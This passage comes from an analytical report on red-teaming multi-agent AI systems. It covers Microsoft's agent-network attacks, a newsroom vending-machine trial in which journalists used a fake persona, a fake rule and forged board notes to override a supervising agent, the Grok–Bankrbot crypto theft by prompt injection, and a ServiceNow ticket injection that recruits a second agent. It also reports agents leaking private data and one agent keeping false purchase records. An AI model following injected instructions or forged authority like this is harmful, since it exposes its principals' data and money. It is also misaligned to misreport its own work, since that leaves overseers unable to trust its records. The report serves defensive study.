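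Outside the laboratory, it is already common for one person to run many agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for organisations that deploy agents, cites security researchers in its discussion of Sybil attacks who could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook. This doesn't prove that any attack took place, since a person may run many agents for honest reasons, but a hundred agreeing accounts on such a site could represent very few people.

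The evidence of actual manipulation is stronger where agents' ratings are tied to money. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain and recording other parties' ratings of them. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study of three blockchains that flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of the reviewers as part of coordinated Sybil campaigns. Pushing a score past the study's trust threshold cost a median of between $0.0027 and $0.055. On Ethereum, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found the inflation concentrated among agents that offered services. Among those with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. All these figures depend on how well the detection method separates coordinated accounts from ordinary ones.

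### The proxy chain

In the last attack, Alice wanted personal details about someone whose agent she never contacted. The person had entrusted that agent with a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. Alice sent one direct message to a different agent, telling it that it was the target's onboarding buddy, a colleague who helps a newcomer settle in, and that it should ask about the target's setup and report back.

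The go-between wrote its own message to the target instead of forwarding Alice's. It introduced itself as the target's new buddy and turned her short order into a friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the target disclosed all four kinds of information, and the go-between passed them to Alice. The questions Microsoft Research quotes are general ones about the user's aims and difficulties, so the target may have volunteered some of the medical details.

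The proxy chain is the clearest example of a relay attack among the four. Neither Alice's name nor her wording reached the target, and the go-between's rewritten request was more convincing than hers. The self-forwarding message, by contrast, carried Alice's instructions from one agent to the next, so a filter that recognised them could have stopped them at any hop.

The go-between also had no need to lie. Alice had used persona manipulation, falsely telling it that it was an onboarding buddy, and it introduced itself as one. The target therefore received a sincere introduction from a real colleague. A rule against sharing health information for onboarding could still have protected the target, which could have applied the rule without knowing where the request began.

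Elsewhere on the platform, agents also sent Alice summaries of other agents' private messages, and one forwarded a message within seconds. Others passed fabricated security alerts on to their own principals, so Alice's claims reached people she had never contacted.

Chugh and colleagues tested a close parallel on a smaller scale. A student's agent asked a mutual acquaintance's agent to host a gathering, invite a particular person, and conceal that the student was behind it. The invited person would see only an invitation from someone they knew. When the agents ran on GPT-5.4, the acquaintance's agent agreed to the concealment in at least one run. Ten runs per configuration are too few to give a precise rate, but the experiment shows that the pattern doesn't require Microsoft's platform or a large network.

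### Warnings that spread between agents

A few of Microsoft's agents became more cautious as the attacks went on. One kept posting warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a generic instruction to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post in the forum. Other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some new agents adopted its norms before anyone had attacked them. Doug's warning to Mira had a similar effect, but it passed between two agents rather than through a public forum.

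Microsoft Research gives no success rates from before and after the manifesto, so it's unclear how much protection the manifesto provided. The agents' use of its language suggests they had absorbed the advice, but some might have refused without it.

The manifesto also spread in much the same way as the smear, which was itself a popular security warning. If a well-liked post can make an agent more careful, a well-liked accusation may also make it turn against an innocent agent. However, an agent can follow advice to keep its principal's data private without trusting the author, while acting on an accusation requires believing the accuser.

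This resistance makes a red team's results harder to interpret. The researchers' own attacks started the discussion that led to the manifesto, so the network had changed by the time of the later attacks. If a later attack fails, the agents may be robust, or they may have read a post that an earlier attack provoked. To repeat a test fairly, the team would have to restore both the agents' memories and the forum to their earlier state.

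### What the proposed defences would stop

Microsoft Research proposes several defences but doesn't report testing them. One is a hop limit, which caps how many times a message can pass from agent to agent. A limit of three would have ended the wallet game after three agents, but it would not have protected the target of the proxy chain, which was only two hops from Alice.

Enforcing a hop limit also requires the platform to recognise when one message continues another. This is easy when an agent forwards a copy. When an agent writes a new message, the platform would have to record what the agent had read that prompted it. Otherwise the go-between's questionnaire would count as the first hop of a new conversation.

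Provenance logs, which record who told whom what, could supply this information. An investigator could use them to trace the questionnaire back to Alice, which no single agent on the platform could do. But a log that people read the next day doesn't stop the leak. To protect the target, the platform would have to attach the origin to the request, so the target could see that the questions started with Alice. The furniture shop's payments agent needs the same information when it receives a refund request.

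Independence checks are meant to establish whether accounts that agree have separate sources. They would expose the three auditors if Alice had registered them all in her own name, but might miss them if she had invented three owners. *AgentValve* instead derives an agent's trustworthiness from its links to agents that others already trust, so a thousand new accounts that vouch only for one another gain no trust. This probably would not have stopped the smear, because Alice worked through an agent that had earned its reputation honestly.

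Microsoft Research also recommends that agents require a stated reason before they act. That would do little against the proxy chain, because the onboarding role was a stated reason. The agent would have to verify the reason with someone who had the authority to assign onboarding buddies.

Stronger identity checks have a similar limit. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of work by the company's AI red team, recommends that agents prove their identity cryptographically and that orchestrators not grant permissions based on roles agents claim for themselves. These measures would weaken the false auditors, whose authority came from their names, but wouldn't affect the go-between, whose identity was genuine.

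### Whether stronger models resist

Some of the models on the platform had already been tested in another Microsoft study. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents ordered meals and hired contractors for invented customers. Some businesses put fake awards, made-up reviews, scare stories about competitors or injected instructions into their descriptions. These had virtually no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and injected instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business.

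Huang and colleagues write that the best models were nearly immune to manipulation in this market, but that even frontier models like GPT-5 struggled in the network. The published results don't show the same model resisting manipulation in the market and giving in to it among peers, which would be strong evidence that networks create new weaknesses. Sonnet 4.5 is not among the models Microsoft Research lists for the network, and Bansal and colleagues report no result for GPT-5 in their discussion of manipulation. GPT-4o was used in both studies, but it had already done badly in the market.

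GPT-4.1 would provide the best comparison, because it mostly resisted the attacks in the market and also ran on the network, but Microsoft Research doesn't report how GPT-4.1 agents did on the network. GPT-4o agents may account for many of the failures, or all the models may have failed about equally. Even results by model wouldn't make the two tests directly comparable, because the attacks differed too. An agent that expects exaggeration in an advertisement may still trust a request from a colleague.

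A model that resists injection can still make bad decisions. Every model in the market strongly favoured the first offer it received, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time. A business could exploit this by answering quickly, without deceiving anyone.

The network post also doesn't give the number of attempts behind each case or the share of agents that refused the auditors. It is unclear how far the researchers scripted the attacks in advance. Huang and colleagues describe the earlier work as relying mostly on hand-designed attacks, so people probably devised these, but the post doesn't mention anyone rewording a request after a refusal, as Negev did with Ash. In the wallet game, the attacker sent only one message after the planning, and a program could have sent it.

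Huang and colleagues then used a program to generate the attacks. It drew on about 2,500 Wikipedia articles to write some 30,000 bargaining strategies, many of them absurd, and a buyer agent used them against a single seller agent. GPT-5.1 sold at a loss in 0.5% of interactions and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, compared with 17.1% for the small model Qwen3-4B. In 1,000 rounds without these strategies, GPT-5.1 never accepted a loss. The researchers argue that human testers tend to try what would fool a human, so they overlook attacks like these. This supports the use of automated probes, although the test involved only two agents and a narrow kind of failure.

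### Could tests of single agents have found these attacks?

Microsoft Research writes of its case studies that "none can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation". Taken literally, this is true almost by definition, because a message can't travel around six agents if there is only one, and a pile-on by 42 agents requires 42 agents. But a simpler test could probably have revealed the weaknesses behind three of the four attacks.

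For the wallet game, a tester could send the message to one agent and see whether it hands over the data and tries to forward the instructions. The attack with the auditors is even easier to reproduce because Alice controlled everyone except the victim. The proxy chain would take two tests, one of whether the go-between accepts the role and writes the questionnaire, and one of whether the target answers it. If both steps succeed, the full chain is likely to work.

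Microsoft Research reports no such trials on its own agents, so it hasn't tested the claim. Other work suggests that at least part of the weakness would show up. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an agent negotiates for its user against another party that may be hostile. The tests found agents vulnerable to appeals to authority and to social proof (claims that others already agree), both of which the false auditors used.

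Chugh and colleagues also describe an attack in which the attacker has several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about a different weekday, then combines the answers into the professor's weekly calendar. This is a chained attack spread over several identities. It targets only one agent, so a single tester with five accounts could try it on the professor's agent alone.

Splitting an attack into parts has drawbacks, though. A tester who plays the go-between has to guess what the real agent would write, and that agent may write something more persuasive. The target may also more readily accept messages from an agent it has dealt with for weeks than from a new test account. The main drawback is that testers have to think of the combination before they can test its parts. They won't write the two tests unless they suspect that one agent might interview another on a stranger's behalf.

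The smear is much harder to reproduce one part at a time. A tester could show one agent a thread full of accusations and see whether it invents another, but the tester would not learn whether the thread would have grown so long, or whether the dissenter's objection would have gained support if it had come earlier. The spread of the manifesto also depended on many agents reading and reusing the same post.

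Microsoft's taxonomy makes a milder claim, that "model-level evaluation alone" will not reveal failures such as misplaced trust between agents. This is easier to defend because it allows that tests with simulated agents might reveal them. A red team with a limited budget could start with those tests and reserve its time on the live network for failures like the smear, where each agent reacts to what the others have just written.

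## A newsroom tests a vending business run by two agents

The agents on Microsoft's platform dealt with each other as peers. A business might instead put one agent in charge of another, so that the supervisor can stop the other from making bad decisions. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tested this arrangement in a snack business in their newsroom, and one journalist used forged company documents to overcome the supervising agent.

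Joanna Stern (2025) describes the three-week trial, which began in mid-November, in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*. Anthropic's red team designed the experiment, and Andon Labs, a start-up that develops businesses run by AI agents, built the hardware and software. Nearly 70 journalists could write to the shopkeeper agent on Slack, a workplace chat app. Anthropic already had a similar shop in its own office, where employees had spent months trying to trick the agent. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), these attempts had slowed, perhaps because the novelty was wearing off, so the company looked for new testers in a place it didn't control.

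### The shopkeeper and its boss

The vending machine was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it by hand and logged what was inside. The shopkeeper agent, Claudius, took requests on Slack, searched the web for products and set the prices on the screen. It had instructions to make a profit and $1,000 to start with.

In the first version, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked alone, and Stern had to approve each purchase. After a week, Anthropic replaced it with a second version on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could place orders of up to $80 without approval. This version added a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and was supposed to keep Claudius under control. The two agents discussed the business in a private chat that Stern could read.

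The approval rule and the $80 limit applied to the business's purchases. Stern mentions no such control on its prices, so a journalist who wanted free snacks only had to persuade the agents.

### A Soviet vending machine

At first only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and Claudius was strict. It refused to order cigarettes or underwear, and ruled out a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then Stern's team opened the channel to the rest of the group. It took Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, hours and more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius eventually announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", during which everything would be free.

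Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set all its prices to zero, although the rule was clearly fake and had no obvious connection to prices.

Long's attack was persona manipulation because it gave the agent a false role. Barry, by contrast, wrote under his own name and left Claudius's role alone, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. Defending against his attack required a way for Claudius to look up the newspaper's actual rules, or an instruction that no rule announced in the chat could change its prices.

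Around the same time, Claudius bought the PlayStation it had earlier refused to buy, along with a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave everything away. A test that ended after the first few days would have recorded a firm refusal. It's unclear what changed Claudius's behavior, because the number of people, the number of attempts and the length of conversations all increased at the same time.

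The purchases are also weak evidence of how well human approval works as a safeguard. Stern still had to approve orders at that stage, so she presumably approved the PlayStation, but she was writing about the experiment and had good reason not to intervene.

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have failed because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. That much conversation could make it more likely to lose track of its goals and rules, which would help explain why persistence worked. If so, Claudius failed because it had too much history, whereas Ash accepted a false owner in a new channel where it had none. A red team that always starts from a fresh conversation would find Ash's weakness but miss one that appears only after a long conversation.

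### The forged board meeting

Seymour began by ending the free promotion. For a while, Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and unusual requests.

Long then returned with a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one. Its stated mission included fun and joy for the newspaper's employees. She also produced notes of a board meeting that listed people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales.

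Both agents recognised the fraud at first. Claudius warned Seymour that Long had posted what looked like fabricated notes in an attempt to take over its authority. Seymour told Claudius to get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and to accept no orders based on the notes until then. Stern describes no such confirmation, but writes that Seymour went into a tailspin, talked things through with Claudius and accepted the coup, after which everything was free again.

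Unlike the furniture shop's payments agent, Seymour had information about where the request began, because Claudius told it who had posted the notes and why they were suspicious. In Microsoft's proxy chain, the target never learnt that Alice was behind the questions. Passing on a request's origin gives the receiving agent a chance to refuse, but the agent can still be persuaded to comply.

Seymour's condition would have provided little protection even if it had held, because any of the four colleagues might have confirmed the meeting for fun. They included Stern herself and a "Rob", probably the Rob Barry who had invented the fake rule. Microsoft's false auditors exploited a similar weakness by vouching for one another, although in that case the attacker had created all the witnesses. Only staff at Anthropic and Andon Labs, which had given Seymour the job, could have reliably told it whether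 it was still in charge.

The financial result is unclear. Stern reports that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red in the first version, before Seymour arrived. Her article's headline mentions a loss of hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, puts the debt at about $1,000 at the end of the trial. Neither account gives a separate figure for the second version, so they don't show how much the coup cost.

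### Why the supervisor added so little

A second check is most useful when it fails on different occasions from the first. Suppose a shopkeeper agent and its supervisor each accept one forged document in five. If their mistakes are independent, one forgery in 25 gets past both. If the supervisor accepts every forgery that the shopkeeper accepts, the figure stays at one in five. To find out how much the supervisor helps, a red team would have to measure how often it catches forgeries that the shopkeeper has already accepted. Its success rate on all forgeries could be misleading.

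One reason to expect Claudius and Seymour to make the same mistakes was that they ran on the same underlying model. Anthropic says this of the pair in its own offices, and adds that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots. For example, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted the terms. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed this out.

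The other reason is that both agents depended on the same evidence. Seymour heard about the board meeting from Claudius and had no company register or list of directors to check this account against. A different model in Seymour's place might have removed some of the shared blind spots, but it would still have had only Long's documents and Claudius's account of them.

The newsroom case doesn't fully fit the simple calculation, since both agents initially got the answer right and only later got it wrong. Their conversation may have been part of the problem. In Anthropic's office, the pair sometimes chatted all night and drifted into talking about "eternal transcendence" without any customer prompting them. Two copies of a model that are inclined to agree may talk each other out of a sound suspicion, although neither Stern nor Anthropic tested whether Seymour would have stayed suspicious alone.

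Seymour's record in Anthropic's office also shows how a supervisor can look stricter than it is. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A red team that counted only discounts would have concluded that the supervisor was working well, even though the business was still giving up revenue through refunds and store credits.

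Andon Labs has safeguards besides the chain of command. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company says its staff can monitor almost every customer interaction, and that it runs separate oversight agents alongside the vending agents to handle the much larger volume of reasoning and tool calls. An overseer that only watches doesn't have to negotiate with the shopkeeper, so the shopkeeper can't wear it down that way. It may still accept a forged document if it has no other evidence. Ordinary software would be more dependable for prices, such as a minimum price that only Andon Labs could change.

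### What improved in Anthropic's own offices

*Project Vend* describes the first phase of Anthropic's shop, in which a single agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the business for about a month and lost money. In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. It told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, whereas the earlier agent had offered a low price and an optimistic date. New tools also helped by letting Claudius see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and suppliers, and collect payment before placing an order. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts.

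Anthropic doesn't credit Seymour, which checked Claudius's work, and suspects that the business may have made money in spite of it. The company was happier with a third agent, Clothius, which took over designing and ordering custom clothing and other branded goods. It thinks Clothius helped partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions over the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. By the company's account, employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which alone would have improved its profits. Anthropic kept control of payments in its offices, so Claudius always had to check with a person before buying anything, while the second newsroom version had more freedom.

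Anthropic saw the clearest gains in dealings with honest customers. It had added no new defences against manipulation, and Claudius remained easy to mislead. When employees voted on a name for the new chief executive, one claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed him without evidence. After a suggestion to rename the winner "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the company's actual chief executive. The people running the project had to step in and give the post to Seymour. Long's forged board meeting worked in much the same way, through an unsupported claim about a collective decision, but nobody in the newsroom stepped in to reverse it.

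### Amateur testers with nothing to lose

The journalists weren't trained in attacking AI systems, and their methods required no technical skill. Long's second attack relied on knowing how companies are set up and how boards remove executives. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told Stern they were the "most eloquent red teamers" he had seen. Journalists bring ideas that a security team might not have, and among nearly 70 of them, some were likely to keep trying after the first refusals.

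The low stakes make the results harder to apply elsewhere. Nobody risked their job by forging board notes to get free crisps, but an employee might hesitate to try this on a real finance system. However, a serious fraudster would probably take more care. Long made little effort to hide what she was doing, and Stern calls the documents obviously AI-generated. Graham also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers to ordinary Claude users, so the same tricks might work less well on a commercial product.

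Comparing the two newsroom versions doesn't isolate the effect of adding a supervisor, because the model and the purchasing rules changed at the same time and the journalists had already had a week to practise. Stern doesn't count the failed attempts, so neither version has an attack success rate. A controlled test would have given one group of journalists a shop with Seymour and another group the same shop without it.

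A later trial seems to show progress, but it used different attacks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana. One editor then had Claude write a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and said the request was approved, and Vendo refused that too. It may have refused because the goods were illegal, whereas the free snacks in the earlier test were legal. Lichtenberg also describes only one letter, while Long spent hours on her first attack alone. Someone would have to give Vendo the forged board notes to find out whether it handles false authority any better.

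Vendo failed when dozens of requests came in at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. Its notes were false even though nobody had tampered with them. A supervising agent that read them would have thought the orders were complete unless it also checked the suppliers' confirmations.

Andon Labs has since used some of what it learnt from the real machines in an automated test. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which suppliers may try to exploit the agent, deliver late or go out of business. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, then found that the supplier had closed. Developers can repeat such situations as often as they like, which the newsroom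 could not. But the deception Futurism describes comes from suppliers and competing agents, one of which steered its rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. To reproduce the coup, the simulation would also need a customer who spends hours on one argument and later returns with forged paperwork.

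## The Grok and Bankrbot theft of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, an outsider used one AI agent to make another pay out cryptocurrency worth about $150,000 to $200,000. Anthropic had invited the journalists to trick Claudius, but this outsider had no such permission. The theft shows that relay attacks also happen outside tests.

The first agent was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly when someone tags it in a post on the social network X. The second was Bankrbot, the X account of the trading service Bankr. People write to Bankrbot in ordinary language, and it buys, sells or transfers cryptocurrency for them using a wallet that Bankr sets up for their X account. Grok's account also had a wallet.

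CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from posts on X and the blockchain record. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok replied with a plain-English translation that tagged Bankrbot and told it to send 3 billion DRB, a token traded on the Base blockchain, to the attacker's address. Bankrbot treated this as an order from the wallet's holder and sent the tokens. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them, and deleted the X profile within minutes of the transfer.

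### How Grok came to have a wallet

Grok's wallet dated from March 2025. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) describes how an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a request and created the token. At the time, an account needed 5 million of Bankr's own tokens to create one, and Grok's wallet didn't have enough, so someone from the Bankrbot community sent them. Users then got Grok to launch 16 more tokens. The creator of such a token receives a share of the trading fees, and within a week Grok's wallet had collected more than half a million dollars.

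The first theft came on the same day as the first token. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) reports that a user prompted Grok on 7 March to hand over about 4 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) in fees. In a post reproduced by BlockTempo (2025), Bankr's founder, known as Deployer, explains that anyone can trigger the payout of a token's fees to its creator. Someone did this for Grok, which put the money in its wallet, and Grok was then tricked into sending it on. This was a short chained attack, since nobody would object to the first step, paying Grok fees it had earned.

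Bankr responded by making Bankrbot ignore Grok. Deployer told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". So Bankr knew fourteen months before the larger theft that strangers could spend Grok's money by getting Grok to post a request, and it had blocked them from doing so.

Other people could easily have missed the warning. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the March events as a hazard because no harm had occurred, and doesn't mention the 4 ETH. It describes Grok as acting autonomously beyond its constraints. According to The Block, Grok only answered users' questions, and Bankrbot acted on the answers. Someone who planned a test from the OECD entry would probably have looked for a chatbot that breaks its rules, although the weakness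 was that Bankrbot treated Grok's answers as instructions.

Deployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent included the block on Grok, but that the developers failed to carry it over when they rewrote the agent. The security vendor Cequence says instead that the block was still there and the attacker got around it with a membership token. Deployer's version is more likely, because he was in a position to know and had little to gain by admitting that his team had lost a safeguard.

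### Why Bankrbot obeyed a translation

Privy, which supplies Bankr's wallets, has published the *Bankr Twitter bot guide*, with instructions for building a similar bot. The guide shows how such a bot can determine whose money to spend. Its code isn't Bankr's own, and the two must differ in places. For instance, the guide's bot pays only other X users, whereas Bankrbot paid a wallet address.

The bot's software regularly checks X for posts that mention the bot. For each one, it records the text and the permanent ID of the account that posted it. A language model turns the text into a structured request with an action, an amount, a token and a recipient. The software then uses the account ID to look up the wallet that will pay, and sends the transaction. It treats the post as sufficient evidence that the wallet's holder wants to make the payment, and never checks this separately.

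This is a reasonable shortcut for most users. People generally write their own posts, so a request from someone's account is usually theirs, unless a thief has their password. But the purpose of Grok's account on X is to publish text at the request of strangers, so a sentence it posts may have come from anyone who wrote to it.

Bankrbot therefore treated another agent's output as authorisation, and the fault was in the rule that connected the two agents. Grok provided a translation when asked, and Bankrbot carried out a transfer order from the account linked to the wallet, as it does for its other users.

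An identity check would not have helped here, because Grok's account really had posted the order. Such a check would have exposed the fake Chris who fooled Ash. The go-between in Microsoft's proxy chain was also genuine, but the target treated it only as a colleague, whereas Bankrbot treated Grok as the owner of the money.

Bankr's public statement after the theft contains the same confusion. Its claim that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet" makes sense if controlling an account means having its password. According to The Block, a holder can also log in to Bankr's website with their X credentials and manage the wallet there. But the attacker only needed to get a reply from the account, which didn't require the password.

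It's also unclear who was responsible for the wallet. Deployer said the wallet had no administrator at xAI, and Bankr said it had neither the keys nor custody of the money. A commentator called Vadim, quoted in Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA*, agrees that xAI had no keys but says Bankr had operational control. The two statements about Bankr may be compatible, because in Privy's guide the bot's software orders each transfer through Privy's service, so the developer can operate a wallet without storing its key. Either way, Bankrbot was spending money for a principal that had apparently never asked it to, and nobody was watching the account for unusual payments.

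### What is established and what is disputed

The transfer itself is well documented. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives the blockchain record of it, and Bankrbot announced the payment on X. Bankr has confirmed that a prompt injection made Grok issue the instruction.

Less is certain about the original message, because the attacker deleted it. CryptoSlate could not review it and relied on other people's descriptions, some of which mention formatting tricks besides Morse code. John writes that nobody has recovered the text, and mentions Morse code only as one technique from similar attacks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies almost every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The explanation of the fault doesn't depend on what the message said, since any request that led Grok to post the same sentence would have had the same effect.

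These reports quote nobody at xAI. John cites a post from Grok's account, which called the event a prompt injection attack and said that AI agents "still need tighter safeguards". The post adds little because it is the chatbot's own output and may just repeat what other users had written.

The sources agree on the number of tokens but not on their value. BeInCrypto and John value them at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, CryptoSlate gives a range of roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and Cryptoast says about $210,000. Some of the difference may come from when each source checked the price, which fell when the attacker sold. The attacker may have received less than any of these sums.

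Accounts differ on the role of the membership token, an NFT (a unique digital item on a blockchain) that marked its holder as a member of the Bankr Club. BeInCrypto and John say that the attacker gave it to Grok's wallet and that it switched on the full set of transfer tools. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), an article for the AI-testing company Giskard, says that it let the agent bypass the standard transfer limits. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker "identified" the NFT in the wallet, and treats it as only part of the explanation.

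The 2025 theft suggests that the NFT did not create the vulnerability. A user got about 4 ETH out of the same wallet on 7 March 2025, and a week later Peaster said the team was still preparing to launch the Bankr Club. Grok's replies could therefore move money before the membership NFT existed. Bankr may have tightened its rules afterwards, in which case the attacker might have needed the NFT to make such a large transfer in 2026.

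If the NFT did unlock transfers, Bankr had made a second mistake by letting a stranger add powers to someone else's wallet. The 5 million tokens that someone sent Grok in 2025 worked in much the same way. A fraud check designed to detect money leaving an account would not flag a gift. Bankr could have prevented this by requiring the wallet's holder to accept a new power before it took effect.

Most of the money seems to have come back. Deployer said that 80% had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some as an informal bug bounty. The DRB Task Force, a community group, objected to this account. According to BeInCrypto, it called the case theft and said the attacker had offered the 80% only after the community identified him. An attacker who had hidden his identity better might have kept everything.

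### Why separate tests could have passed

Suppose a red team had tested Grok on its own. The testers ask it to translate an encoded message, and it does so correctly. The result contains no dangerous information or abuse, only a request to send tokens. Grok's reply doesn't move any money, and Grok has no payment tool of its own for the testers to try to misuse. Unless they know that another program acts on Grok's posts, they have little reason to record a failure.

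A test of Bankrbot alone could also find no problem. A tester asks for a payment from their own wallet, which Bankrbot makes, and then for one from someone else's wallet. A bot built like the one in Privy's guide can't make the second payment, because it always takes the money from the wallet of whoever posted the request. The testers might reasonably conclude that users can spend only their own money.

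Rivera Campos recommends automated probes that would mostly have tested one agent at a time. One sends encoded instructions, and others check whether an agent stays within its powers or enforces its access rules. The access-rule probes might have caught the problem with the NFT. She also advises developers to treat decoded text as a possible injection before passing it to anything that can act. This addresses the link between the agents, but xAI would have to apply it to every public reply without knowing which bots on X might be reading it.

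Testing Bankrbot together with a chatbot would have exposed the fault. The test requires a chatbot account that answers the public and has a few dollars in its wallet, and a tester with no rights to that wallet. The tester publicly asks the chatbot for a reply that contains a transfer order, and the system fails if any money moves. Bankr could have run this test without xAI's help by setting up its own chatbot account. That would also have shown whether Bankrbot was safe with chatbots in general or only ignored Grok.

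A tester would first have to realise that Grok and Bankrbot formed a system. According to The Block, an ordinary X user connected them by asking Grok for a name that Bankrbot could use. A test plan based on either product alone could easily leave out the other, which is one reason to test the connections between agents as well as each agent.

Bankr had known about the connection since March 2025, though. A simple program that repeated the joint test after every change to the agent would probably have revealed that the rewrite had removed the block. The theft is therefore not evidence that people can find failures that automated probes miss.

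### Controls outside the conversation

After the theft, Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok's account. It also pointed users to three optional controls, which BeInCrypto describes as new and CryptoSlate as already available. Two restrict API keys, the credentials other programs use to connect to Bankr. Those two controls wouldn't have stopped this attack because it came through a post on X. The third stops Bankrbot from acting on X replies for a given account. It would have stopped the theft, but only if someone responsible for Grok's wallet had turned it on.

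A default limit doesn't depend on such a person. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, a support page, lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, which apply however the wallet is accessed. At that rate, it would take 348 days to move $174,000. The page doesn't say when Bankr introduced the limits. Either they came after the theft, or they didn't apply to Grok's wallet.

CryptoSlate also recommends that a human confirm before an agent sends money. The confirmation would have to come through a separate channel, because if Bankrbot had replied on X asking Grok to confirm the transfer, the attacker could have prompted Grok to post a yes.

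## Workplace agents that recruit or trust other agents

Unlike Grok and Bankrbot, which became a system by accident, agents in office software may be connected on purpose by the supplier so that they can help each other. In November 2025, the cloud security company AppOmni described how a user with very few rights could exploit such a connection in Now Assist, the AI product of the business-software company ServiceNow. The user wrote a support ticket, and agents working for an administrator copied into it another ticket that the user had no right to read.

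### How Now Assist agents find each other

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent to help. Aaron Costello, who did the research for AppOmni, writes that most users and even administrators don't realise this component exists.

Three conditions had to hold for one agent to enlist another, and all three held by default. The agents' language model had to support discovery, and both models a customer could choose did. The agents had to be on the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that a customer deployed to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be labeled "discoverable", a label ServiceNow applied when someone published the agent.

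The label "discoverable" gave administrators little warning that other agents could send an agent requests. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, a help page from May 2025, explains that a discoverable agent starts when it matches something a user has said. An administrator who read this would expect requests from people and might not think of other agents. The page supports Costello's statement to The Hacker News (2025) that the settings are easy to overlook.

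### One ticket that copies another

Costello tested two agents that ServiceNow supplies ready-made. One categorises support tickets, so it has to read them. The other manages records and can read, create and change tickets. He made both available in a chat channel that only the administrator could use. He also created a low-privilege user who could write tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack had five steps:

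1. The low-privilege user wrote a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one before continuing its normal work, with help from other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator set the categorising agent to work on the new ticket.
3. The categorising agent read the description, followed it, and enlisted the record-management agent through the Orchestrator.
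4. The record-management agent opened the restricted ticket and copied its text into the attacker's ticket, using the administrator's rights.
5. The low-privilege user opened their own ticket and read the stolen text.

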